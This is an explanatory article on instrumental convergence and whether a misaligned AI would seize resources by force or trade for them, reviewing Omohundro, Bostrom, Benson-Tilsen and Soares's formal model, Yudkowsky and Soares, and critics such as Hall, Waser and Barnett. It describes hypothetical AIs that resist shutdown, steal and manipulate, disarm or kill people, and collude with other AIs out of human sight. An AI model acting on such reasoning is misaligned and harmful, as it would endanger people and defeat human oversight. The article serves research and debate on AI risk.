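# Would a misaligned AI seek control of resources and energy, and would it use force?

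## What the claim says and where it came from

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would try to gain control of energy, computing power, materials and money, and that people would be left with too little. Others think it would buy and bargain for what it needed, and some doubt that it would have a strong tendency to seek control of resources. One of the oldest examples in the debate involves mathematics.

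Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. More computers would let it search faster through the enormous number of possible proofs, so it might decide to turn the Earth into supercomputers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tells this version of the story, taking it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The story's exact origin is a little uncertain. According to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), the idea only "possibly" comes from Minsky, and in that version the machine converts the whole solar system. Minsky certainly had the general worry. *AI prediction case study 5* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh) cites his 1984 afterword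 to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* and counts him among those who argued that AIs would behave dangerously unless their makers programmed them exceptionally well.

The machine in the story doesn't have to dislike people. Its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is a proof. Computers are only an instrumental goal, because it wants them to help it get the proof. (Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it chooses its actions by how well it expects them to bring that thing about.) Its builders wanted a proof too, but they assumed they would still have a planet afterwards, and nobody wrote that into the goal. The result is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended in ways that matter to people. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a chess program can beat a human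 player without feeling competitive. By the same reasoning, an AI could secure resources without feeling greedy.

"Resources" means the energy, matter, space, money and compute that an agent can use. Compute is the chips and electricity that run AI systems, and an agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal.

### From a chess robot to a general thesis

Minsky's story concerns one machine with one goal. Steve Omohundro, who came to the question from mathematics and machine learning, generalized the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would share several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid damage, and acquire resources and use them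 efficiently.

The argument, published in Omohundro (2008), assumes little about the system except that it can predict the consequences of its actions and chooses the ones it believes most likely to meet its goals. All computation and physical action need space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). The paper's next sentence is the core of the claim: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference website about AI, quotes that sentence in full.

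*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk given in March 2008, illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. Another speaker at the event had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro replied that chess machines could do harm too. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to break into other computers, copy itself onto them and steal resources, and it does not start out caring whom it hurts. In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot also has a use for money, which it can spend on chess books and tutors. This gives it a motive to rob banks, and its goal of winning at chess gives it no reason not to.

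Four years after the talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) sets out two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Resources are one of his five examples, along with self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking and better technology.

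He thought "drive" was an unfortunate word because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their other aims, mostly by keeping them out of trouble, but no one would normally say they have a drive to file taxes.

Bostrom's statement moves quickly from "would help" to "is likely to pursue", but an agent may not pursue a strategy that helps if it has a better option. In Arbital's example, someone who cares only about getting to San Francisco would do better to pay $20,000 for a plane ticket than to stay at home, but a sensible traveller would not pay that when another seller asks $400. To count as convergent, a strategy must therefore be part of the best plan an agent could find, not just better than doing nothing, and this must be true for most goals (Arbital sets an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 90 percent). "Get more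 resources" plausibly passes this test because it is so general. It is hard to think of a way to make more of almost anything that works better with fewer resources. "Get more resources by digging with pickaxes" is much less likely to pass. Taking resources from people by force is also one of the narrower strategies, so it needs a separate argument.

### Four links

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished a weak claim, that an AI could end up with Omohundro's drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They thought Omohundro had given good evidence for the weak claim, but that the strong one depended on extra assumptions. They noted that a drive for resources is only a problem if the AI acts on it dangerously, for instance at the cost of human lives. They called it "plausible but unproven" that a realistic AI would do so.

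It helps to cut the argument more finely than they did. The prediction that a misaligned AI would seize resources at human expense needs four things to be true:

1. More resources would be useful to the AI.
2. It would in fact pursue them.
3. It would pursue them so far that people go short.
4. It would get them by coercion.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. For example, more flour would be useful to a baker because she could bake more bread, but her storeroom is full and her oven is busy all day, so she doesn't order any. If she buys another oven and does order more, the mill still has plenty, and every other baker in town gets as much as he wants. If the harvest then fails and she buys all the flour in town at the asking price, the other bakers have nothing to bake with, though she has robbed and cheated nobody. She has done everything the prediction describes only if she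 also breaks into the mill, threatens the miller or pays with a forged cheque. Coercion is not simply a worse degree of taking too much, because she could also steal a single sack from a full mill, which would be coercion without a shortage.

Bostrom himself gives conditions under which an AI may not seek resources even though they would be useful to it. It may lack efficient ways to collect them or to turn raw matter into something it can use, so the effort may use more resources than it yields. Competitors of similar power may also have already secured the available resources.

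Bostrom's best-known example of how far an AI might pursue resources is the paperclip maximizer, which is given the task of making paperclips and turns as much matter as it can into them. Its goal has no upper limit, but a footnote to his 2012 paper considers the harder case of an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. This AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly and met every specification, so it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, and the AI continues only if using the resources sacrifices nothing it values and it has nothing better to do. Arbital allows for an AI that would stop because its makers deliberately gave it a task it can finish within a limited region, time and effort, and a goal that includes a penalty for large effects on the world.

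An AI might also gather a great deal and still leave people enough. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite as a critic, argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. If he is right, the prediction is wrong about people going short, even if an AI finds resources useful and acquires them.

### Coercive and non-coercive means

Coercive acquisition means getting resources by force, threat, theft or fraud. Non-coercive acquisition means getting them by production, discovery, purchase, trade or freely made agreement.

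Omohundro wrote in 2013 that if others have resources, AI systems will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He lists peaceful and violent means together and gives no rule for which an AI would choose, or when. He singles out as good news that systems would also have reason to find new ways of using existing resources, and gives solar and fusion energy as examples.

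The chess robot shows that an AI with a simple goal has no built-in reason to prefer trade to theft, which is a weaker claim than that it would prefer theft. A robot that cares about neither honesty nor crime will weigh each option's downsides and chance of success, and a bank robbery can fail, bring in the police, or scare off future trading partners. Omohundro's remedy partly depends on such downsides deterring an AI. He observed that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm, and he proposed a similar legal structure for machines, together with cooperative goals.

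Others who share his worry also think an AI's choice of means would depend on its circumstances. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, agents trade as long as trading gains them more than force or other means would. Bostrom imagines an AI that calculates digits of pi and behaves well towards people because that serves its goal, until it expects that destroying them would let it calculate more digits. On this view, a weak AI's good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong, and how often an AI would use force depends on facts about its situation that do not follow from instrumental convergence.

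Some ways of getting resources are hard to classify as either voluntary or coercive. Manipulation, which Omohundro lists between trade and theft, is probably the hardest. An AI that lies about what it is selling commits fraud, which is coercive. But an AI might say only true things, skillfully chosen to play on a buyer's fear or loneliness. The buyer would have agreed to the deal, but whether he agreed freely is debatable.

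Buying up a whole supply is also awkward because it can leave people short without coercing anyone. If an AI paid the market price for all the spare electricity in a region, every seller would be content, and the purchase would be non-coercive by the definition above. But households and hospitals might still face blackouts or bills they could not pay, which could be about as bad for them as if someone had stolen the power. A similar problem arises with resources that nobody owns yet. Omohundro expected systems to try to be first into any new region of space, partly because whoever arrives first can keep others from using what is there. That takes nothing from any present owner, though it may leave latecomers with nothing.

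The disagreement has three broad positions. Omohundro, Bostrom, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares hold that a sufficiently capable agent would by default gather as many resources as it could use, by force where that worked better, unless its makers took care to give it goals that prevented this. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, two earlier writers whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to answer, hold that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so an intelligent system would have strong reasons to deal fairly with people. The philosopher David Thorstad holds that nobody has shown that AI systems would have a drive to gather resources that is strong enough to be dangerous, and Steven Pinker and Mark Pagel have also seen no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values.

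## The case that a capable agent takes every resource it can use

Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give the fullest version of the view that an AI would gather everything it could use. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly capable AI, and Soares is its president. The AI they describe, like the machine in Minsky's story, gives no weight to what happens to people when it compares plans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line on this, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

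Soares gives several ways an AI indifferent to people could kill them. It could use living things as fuel, because they store energy. It could also surround the Sun with collectors and let the Earth freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence (an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) might build another, which could compete with the first. That possibility would give the AI a reason to disarm people even if the Earth held nothing it could use, but would lead it to kill them only if that were the easiest way to disarm them. Soares thinks it probably would be, because the alternative he considers is making everything the AI owns robust against whatever people build next.

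Tipler objected that resources are too abundant for a powerful agent to bother with ours. Soares thinks this compares the wrong quantities, because an AI that can mine asteroids can take the Earth as well. In his view, the AI would gain from using the Earth's living things if they yielded more energy than it spent on getting it, however much more there is elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many people care about chimpanzees, and the threat to them does not come from hatred. Both species are endangered because people wanted land and wood, and took more land even when they already had plenty.

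In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to you unless he has a reason to. Yudkowsky means the comparison narrowly, and it does answer the claim that abundance alone would protect people. But Arnault already has the $77, whereas people now use the Earth's sunlight, and taking $77 from somebody is more trouble than declining to give it. An AI that is indifferent to people might not find the sunlight worth that trouble, depending on how strong it is compared with them.

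### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier tried to state the argument precisely enough to prove parts of it. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, Benson-Tilsen wrote the paper, with contributions from Soares, for a poster at a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. The mathematics is not difficult, and they warn that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The model adds a list of the conditions under which an agent would or would not leave part of the world alone.

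The model's universe consists of separate regions. Each region is in some state, and at every time step the agent chooses one action for each region. The action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions. The resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can use up resources, give them back or produce new ones, and any that are given back or produced go into the pool. The agent can always do nothing, which requires no resources. Resources include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. The model can represent space travel, for example, by making a distant region unresponsive until the agent has used the resources needed for the journey.

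The agent assigns a number to every state that each region could be in, and its total utility is the sum of those numbers when everything is over:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is how much the agent values it. A strategy is a complete schedule of actions and allotments, and the agent carries out the feasible strategy with the highest U.

Because the agent's utility is a sum over regions, the state of one region never changes how much the agent values another. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources. The agent is indifferent to h, the region where people live, if U_h is the same whatever state h is in. Such an agent acts in h only for the resources.

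A null action yields no new resources, because everything that comes out had already gone in. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start, but loses none of them and yields new ones at some point. If it needs no resources to start, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. This example fits their definition only if making a panel and running it count as one long action, because each action must return what it used. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it needs only resources that those plans leave spare.

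### Why the agent takes something

The first theorem applies when the agent is indifferent to h and h offers a cheap lunch compatible with one of the agent's best strategies. In that case, at least one best strategy takes new resources from h. Another strategy that takes nothing might be just as good, so the agent does not have to take the lunch.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent has to act in region h. Let u be the best score the agent can reach across the other regions without resources from h. Suppose that a better plan b exists for those regions, with U(b) > u, and that a compatible cheap lunch in h would supply the resources b needs. Then every best strategy includes at least one non-null action in h.

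Since the agent is indifferent to h, that region adds the same constant, k, to its score whatever happens there. Taking the cheap lunch and carrying out b scores U(b) + k. A strategy that gets nothing new out of h scores at most u + k, which is less. So no strategy that leaves h's resources alone can be the best.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about h to some extent. Let Δ be the difference between the values the agent gives to the best and the worst states h could be in. If U(b) > u + Δ, every best strategy still includes a non-null action in h. The reason is that nothing the agent does in h can cost it more than Δ there, and it gains more than Δ elsewhere. In symbols:

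U(b) + min U_h > u + Δ + min U_h = u + max U_h

The left side is the agent's score if it takes the resources and makes h as bad as possible by its own standards. The right side is the highest score it could get if it took nothing and h ended up perfect.

The theorems establish less than Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue when introducing the model, which is that intelligent rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". They show that the agent takes something from h, which could be a single sack of grain. The paper also uses "seizing" for any action that makes the agent's pool grow, so buying the grain would count. The theorems therefore support two steps in the argument, that resources are useful to an agent and that it would pursue them. They do not show that people would go short or that the agent would use force.

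If people could ensure that a raid on their region would consume more resources than it gained, the raid would not be a "cheap lunch", and the theorems would not imply that the agent would attempt it.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example, the Bit Universe, for the claim that the agent takes nearly everything. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. In every region, the agent can burn one bit per time step, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can also spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The agent wants 1s, and it gives each region a weight that determines how much a 1 there is worth.

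Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in the first, which is set to 1111, and the second is set to 0000. The agent starts with no energy. It gives each 1 in the second region a weight of 1 and each 1 in the human region a weight of 0.

If the agent leaves the human region alone, its only fuel is the other region. It burns one 0 to flip another, then does the same again, and ends with XX11, a score of 2. If it burns the human region instead, it gets four units of energy, flips all four 0s and scores 4, so it chooses to burn the human region.

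Now suppose that each 1 in the human region is worth w to the agent:

| Plan | Human region at the end | Other region at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human region alone | 1111 | XX11 | 2 + 4w |
| Burn two of its bits | XX11 | X111 | 3 + 2w |
| Burn all four | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |

Burning one bit or three is never best, because the odd unit of energy gains the agent nothing. Burning all four beats leaving the region alone when 4 > 2 + 4w, that is, when w < 1/2. When w > 1/2, leaving the region alone is best, and when w = 1/2, the plans to burn none, two or four bits each score 4. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, with u = 2, U(b) = 4 and Δ = 4w.

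A weight of one half is a lot of concern, since this agent could value people's bits at 40 percent of its own and still burn every one of them. But the weight required depends on how scarce energy is. If the agent had started with four spare units, it could have flipped all its 0s without touching the human region, and any weight above zero would have been enough to save that region. Abundant energy reduces how much an agent has to care about people to spare them, but it doesn't protect them from an agent that is wholly indifferent.

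The example also favors the human region, because 1111 is exactly the state the agent likes best. Suppose instead that the region is 1010 and people want it that way. The agent now scores 2 + 2w if it leaves the region alone. If it burns the region's two 0s, it can end with three 1s in the other region and score 3 + 2w, which is higher for any w. So even an agent that cares a great deal about the region, by its own measure, will not leave it as people want it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the same outside the model, because human preferences are complicated and an AI's preferences would have no particular connection with them.

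They also prove a general result for the indifferent agent. If the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, every best strategy burns all the human bits or all but one. If two were left and a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two human bits to flip that 0 to a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned a bit outside the human region, and it could have burned a human bit instead. Either way, it would end with one more 1.

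This result depends on the agent still having much to gain. If the other region had started at 1111, the agent would have scored 4 without acting, and it would have gained nothing by burning the human region.

### When it would trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept Hall and Waser's point that trade is useful, but their agent trades only while trading gains it more resources than taking them would. They call it "a reasonable assumption" that trade would be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

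The paper has no bargaining example, but the small universe above can illustrate when an agent might trade and when it might take. Suppose w is zero and people would give the agent two units of energy for something it can provide at no loss to itself. Trading raises its score from 2 to 3. Taking all four bits unopposed raises it to 4, so the agent takes them. But if people fought back and the agent lost three units of energy in the fight, it would have one left, which is not enough to raise its score above 2, so it would do better to trade. The theorems don't distinguish between these outcomes, because buying energy and stealing it are both non-null actions.

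So the argument that the agent would use force needs another premise, that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine an agent that could cover the land with robotic laboratories and that people could not stop. If building the laboratories yielded far more than trade, the agent would build them, with little regard for whether anyone could live there afterwards.

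Soares also thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people, even if they had something to sell, once it could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. The supplement's page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* supports this with chess, where a person and a program together play better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. It also cites doctors who, with an AI's help, often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does by itself. These examples are weak evidence that people would be useful for almost nothing. Chess has fixed rules, and a program needs nothing from anyone during a game. The examples show that an AI can stop needing human help at a particular task, but not how soon that would be true of everything an AI needs.

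### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the agent as a perfect maximiser that always finds the best feasible strategy, which they admit amounts to assuming it is more or less omniscient. Real systems have to rely on rough methods, and the model can't show which strategies such a system would find. They argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful enough approximation to one very likely would too, if it could work out how. That is plausible for an agent that is trying to maximise something, but it tells us less about a system that doesn't behave like a maximiser.

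The separate regions are another simplification. Real physics has no such boundaries, as they point out, and smoke or heat from one place drifts into the next. The model therefore can't represent people who die as a side effect of something the agent does elsewhere, which is one of the dangers Soares describes. But it also leaves out a constraint on the agent, which acts in every region at once, so taking the Earth never delays its work on the asteroids. An agent with a limited number of machines would have to decide where to send them first.

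The model also leaves out the burdens of holding resources. The proofs rely on the assumption that having more can only widen the agent's options, since it can leave anything it doesn't need idle without any drawback. A real stockpile needs storage and guards, and it may alarm the neighbours.

The model does not properly treat rival agents. It can include them only if we assume that the agent can already predict what will happen in the regions they occupy. That prediction is assumed to cover threats, alliances and bargaining, so the model does not analyze them. This is a serious gap in an argument about whether an AI would trade with people or overpower them, because people are agents who respond to what the AI does.

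Later formal work also reached guarded conclusions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But he thought the claim might not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because one can't always rank its options by how much power they give. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad criticises a family of theorems that includes Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results and later ones by the AI researcher Alex Turner.

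Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not claim that every powerful AI would be dangerous. People could avoid building agents that maximise anything, or they could give an agent a goal that includes what people care about. One alternative to a maximiser is an agent that "satisfices", which Herbert Simon described in 1956 as accepting any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe by itself, because such an agent could get a good-enough result by building a second agent that maximises.

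### Wants that never run out

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is a prediction that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in the book and its supplement without equations, and they also describe an agent with messier goals. On the supplement's page about instrumental convergence, they suppose that an AI might care about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping people happy, alive and free.

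In the Bit Universe, an agent that wanted nothing more had no reason to burn the human region. Yudkowsky and Soares think a real AI would almost never be in that position. A person who has enough oxygen may still want ever more wealth, and would then never be fully satisfied. Similarly, even if an AI could fulfil a thousand goals with the output of one nuclear power station, a single open-ended goal would still give it a use for all other resources.

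Even a goal that looks finite might be open-ended, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that only wants to paint a particular car red. It could check the colour endlessly and build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

The logic holds, but such an AI would gain very little from taking more resources. Suppose it is already 99.9999 percent sure that the car is red, and that using up the Earth would raise this to 99.99999 percent. The gain is less than a millionth of the goal's full value to it. Theorem 3 requires the gain to exceed whatever the agent would lose by ruining the human region, so a very slight concern for people could be enough to save them, and so might a slight risk of failure. The car painter is therefore a much weaker example than an AI that can always get more of what it wants, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

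Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with limited wants could still be deadly. It might want only a few solar systems, but it would start from the Earth, and the most direct way to reach the rest might be to use the Earth up. It might also see people as a threat, or as competitors for the solar system it wanted. These reasons apply even if the AI's wants are not endless, as long as its project is very large and sparing people would get in its way. Those conditions are more plausible for some goals than for others.

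Yudkowsky also argues that AI companies would not settle for an easygoing AI. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. They want systems that can cure cancer, and he thinks that kind of work requires a machine that keeps trying when its first ideas fail. He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that plays for every pawn even when it is winning easily. A program that gave away pawns once victory was assured would be possible, but no simpler to make.

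The commercial half of this argument is persuasive, since companies do have reasons to prefer a system that finishes difficult jobs. But persisting at a job is different from wanting more after the job is done. Stockfish never gives up a pawn without a reason, yet it has never tried to acquire resources outside the game. Yudkowsky also argues that a system with many uncontrolled goals would probably have at least one that extends over the whole world, because a goal with neat limits in space, time and effort needs extra machinery. He sketches this technical argument in the essay but doesn't prove it.

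### Whether a little care would be enough

Perhaps the most hopeful reply is that an AI might care about people slightly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* includes a version based on how people treat animals. People care a little about what cows want, even though cows have no power over them. They kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, but not for a negligible gain. If an AI cared about people in that way, and gave up almost nothing by leaving them the Earth, it might do so.

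In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to care about people merely because its training data mentions such concern. Even if it did, and spent a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", they think the result could be terrible. The AI might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. It might grant any wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. Or it might edit people to suit its other preferences, just as people who love nature might get rid of its more agonising parasites if they could.

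The region that read 1010 illustrates this problem. The agent valued something different there from what people valued, so caring more about the region didn't preserve it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject the picture of an AI that has all the right values but gives them little weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their scenarios are illustrations, not predictions, and they call their conclusion a "top guess". The two sides disagree about what kind of concern an AI would have. If it cared about some state of the world that happened to involve people, that could go wrong in countless ways. If it cared about what actual people want, it could ask them, and few would choose those outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the second kind of concern as a very small target, which people in a hurry would probably miss. They have not shown how small it is, and nobody on the other side has shown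 that training reliably hits it.

### Several AIs at once

The 2016 model barely covers rival agents, but the supplement discusses them. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to some people's hope that a world with many AIs would need property rights and the rule of law, and that these would cover people too. They say it is hard to predict whether there would be several AIs of similar strength or one dominant AI. If there were several, they expect the AIs to respect one another's property but not ours. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief, and they likewise see no reason why one AI should distrust another for robbing people.

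Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest how the AIs could make agreements that exclude people. Two AIs might inspect each other's workings to check that neither plans to cheat, or jointly build a third that both trust to act for them. People could do neither, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one. If AIs could inspect each other this way, they could make firm deals with each other that they couldn't make with us. But it is very uncertain whether they could, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it might be hard.

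Their other argument is that property rights need somebody to enforce them. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They are confident that humans would soon be in charge, though nobody could predict when or how the arrangement would end. The comparison assumes that the AIs are already far stronger than people, which is disputed. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. In that earlier period, people would have leverage that the mice lack, because the AIs would still depend on them for electricity and chips.

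## The case that it would trade and buy rather than seize

A misaligned AI could want as many resources as Omohundro and Bostrom expect and still pay for all of them. Hall and Waser thought that cooperation is a convergent instrumental goal, because an agent that steals will soon run out of partners.

### Why a selfish machine might be honest

Hall made the argument in *Ethics for Machines*, a December 2006 lecture. He expected evolution to favour self-interest in AIs, as it has in animals. Once AIs help to design other AIs, he argued, those that promote their own ideas will have more influence on the next generation than those that promote somebody else's. But he thought a selfish AI might still have good reason to behave morally. His evidence came from computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in the early 1980s.

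In the tournaments, small programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or cheats. Whatever one player does, the other scores more in that round by cheating. Programs that scored well got more copies in the next generation. Cooperative programs came to dominate because they did well when they met each other, while the cheats kept cheating each other. Hall noticed that the program that emerged from a population was often slightly nicer than the population around it, and he called this progression the "moral ladder". An AI could learn about the ladder by reading, without first being caught cheating. It could also publish the code that defined its goals, so that other AIs could see it was trustworthy.

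Hall thought that planning further ahead would make an AI more honest too. Early chess programs sometimes took a pawn with the queen because they did not look one move further and see that they would lose the queen. A thief can make a similar mistake, and his chance of being caught rises with the number of intelligent minds around him. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall adds that an AI that expects to live forever has to keep its crimes secret forever.

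The chapter also considers what there is to steal, citing a 2006 World Bank document that put wealth in high-income countries at $439,063 per person. Natural resources such as farmland made up only 2 percent of this, and about 80 percent was intangible, mostly people's skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. Hall concludes that lying and stealing are profitable only in the very short term. But skills and institutions are worth something to an AI only while it needs people's work. If it stopped needing people, it could still use the other 20 percent, such as natural resources, factories and roads, and it could take those by force.

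Hall acknowledged weaknesses in his case. AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, and an early lead in acquiring resources might widen the gap, which could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. He also observed that the nicer programs "get eaten alive" when they are put back among the cheats of an earlier generation. His hopes for people therefore depend partly on timing. He expected a full decade between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than humans, and he thought no single group would control what happened in between.

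Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, went further and argued that ethical behaviour is an "attractor", a state that intelligent agents tend to move towards from many starting points. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) restated this as a reply to Omohundro, arguing that any AI with enough foresight would realise that it can ignore everyone else's interests only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He also listed community among the things that help with almost any goal, along with survival and the efficient use of resources.

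Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had replied in 2010 that an AI might be too powerful for people to threaten. Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than one immense mind, so even an AI nobody could threaten would eventually find it better to be sociable. This is a weak argument that humans would be safe, because other AIs could provide the diversity. Waser also admits that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath long enough to be a problem. His remedy is to give AIs moral emotions they cannot edit, so he does not rely on self-interest alone to keep people safe.

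### Barnett's argument for lawful wealth

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, points out that an AI might do what a person wants because it shares the person's values, or because it gets something in return. He does not assume that AIs would become moral. A paperclip maximizer could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips. People already deal with strangers this way. A cook and a customer can both be happy with the sale of a meal without having the same values.

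Barnett thinks a takeover would usually be a bad plan for such an AI. It might fail, and the AI could then be destroyed or punished. Even planning it would be risky, because somebody might discover the plot, and each ally the AI recruited would make discovery more likely. War also tends to destroy some of what is being fought over, so both sides could usually do better by making a deal.

An extremely capable AI would have even less need to take these risks, because its abilities would earn it extremely high wages. It could build wealth lawfully and, according to Barnett, lose nothing by its own standards. He thinks the case is even stronger if no small group of AIs could take over the world, since a plot to do so would then need many participants.

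The claim that the AI would lose nothing is too strong. If it buys a power station, it has to give the owner something it could have used itself, which it would keep if it managed to steal the station. As in the Bit Universe, buying is better for the AI only if it would lose more by fighting. Barnett also makes the more careful claim that a compromise could be worth more to an AI than an attempted takeover, and the risks he lists support that.

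Barnett argues that AIs would have reasons not to take what people own, even if they became much stronger than people and were tempted to. He compares people in that position to retirees, who keep a lot of wealth even though they could not physically defend it from younger people. In his view, AIs would inherit human norms about property and want to preserve the rule of law because it lets them make long-term plans. Each AI would also know that newer models would eventually make it obsolete, so it would not want to set a precedent for robbing those who have fallen behind.

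One objection is that a norm would not restrain an AI that expected to get away with theft. Its own theft would hardly affect whether the norm survived, so it might as well steal before others did. Barnett replies that this confuses individual theft with seizing the wealth of a whole population. Laws would punish individual thieves, and the norm only has to prevent the collective decision that a mass seizure would require.

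This answers the objection about a single thief, but it doesn't show that the norm would cover humans. No AI expects to become human the way young people expect to grow old. AIs that worried about becoming obsolete could agree to protect old AIs and nobody else, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Human safety would then depend mainly on the norms AIs had inherited from people. Barnett accepts that AIs may need some cultural assimilation and inclination to compromise, though not our exact goals. An AI like that is less alien than the indifferent maximiser in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, so the two sides' predictions are partly about different kinds of AI.

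Barnett also points out that simple economic models often treat people, companies and countries as indifferent to one another's goals, yet do not usually predict war, because both sides can avoid the losses of fighting by striking a deal. This is a good reply to the claim that a difference in values is enough to cause a war. But countries do fight wars, and economists have not agreed on why. One possible explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it becomes stronger. An AI whose power was growing quickly could easily be in that position.

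### Bees, plankton and ants

Supporters of a related argument, drawn from evolution and game theory, observe that species and groups with conflicting aims often settle into an arrangement short of destruction. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers mostly avoid jellyfish, and people ignore most plankton.

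Supporters add that destroying an opponent tends to get harder as the fight goes on, because the survivors adapt and retaliate. Rival companies often find it cheaper to look for new customers than to try to ruin each other. A more capable AI could eliminate people more easily, but it could also more easily avoid them or cooperate with them, so on this view greater capability alone is no reason to expect a worse outcome.

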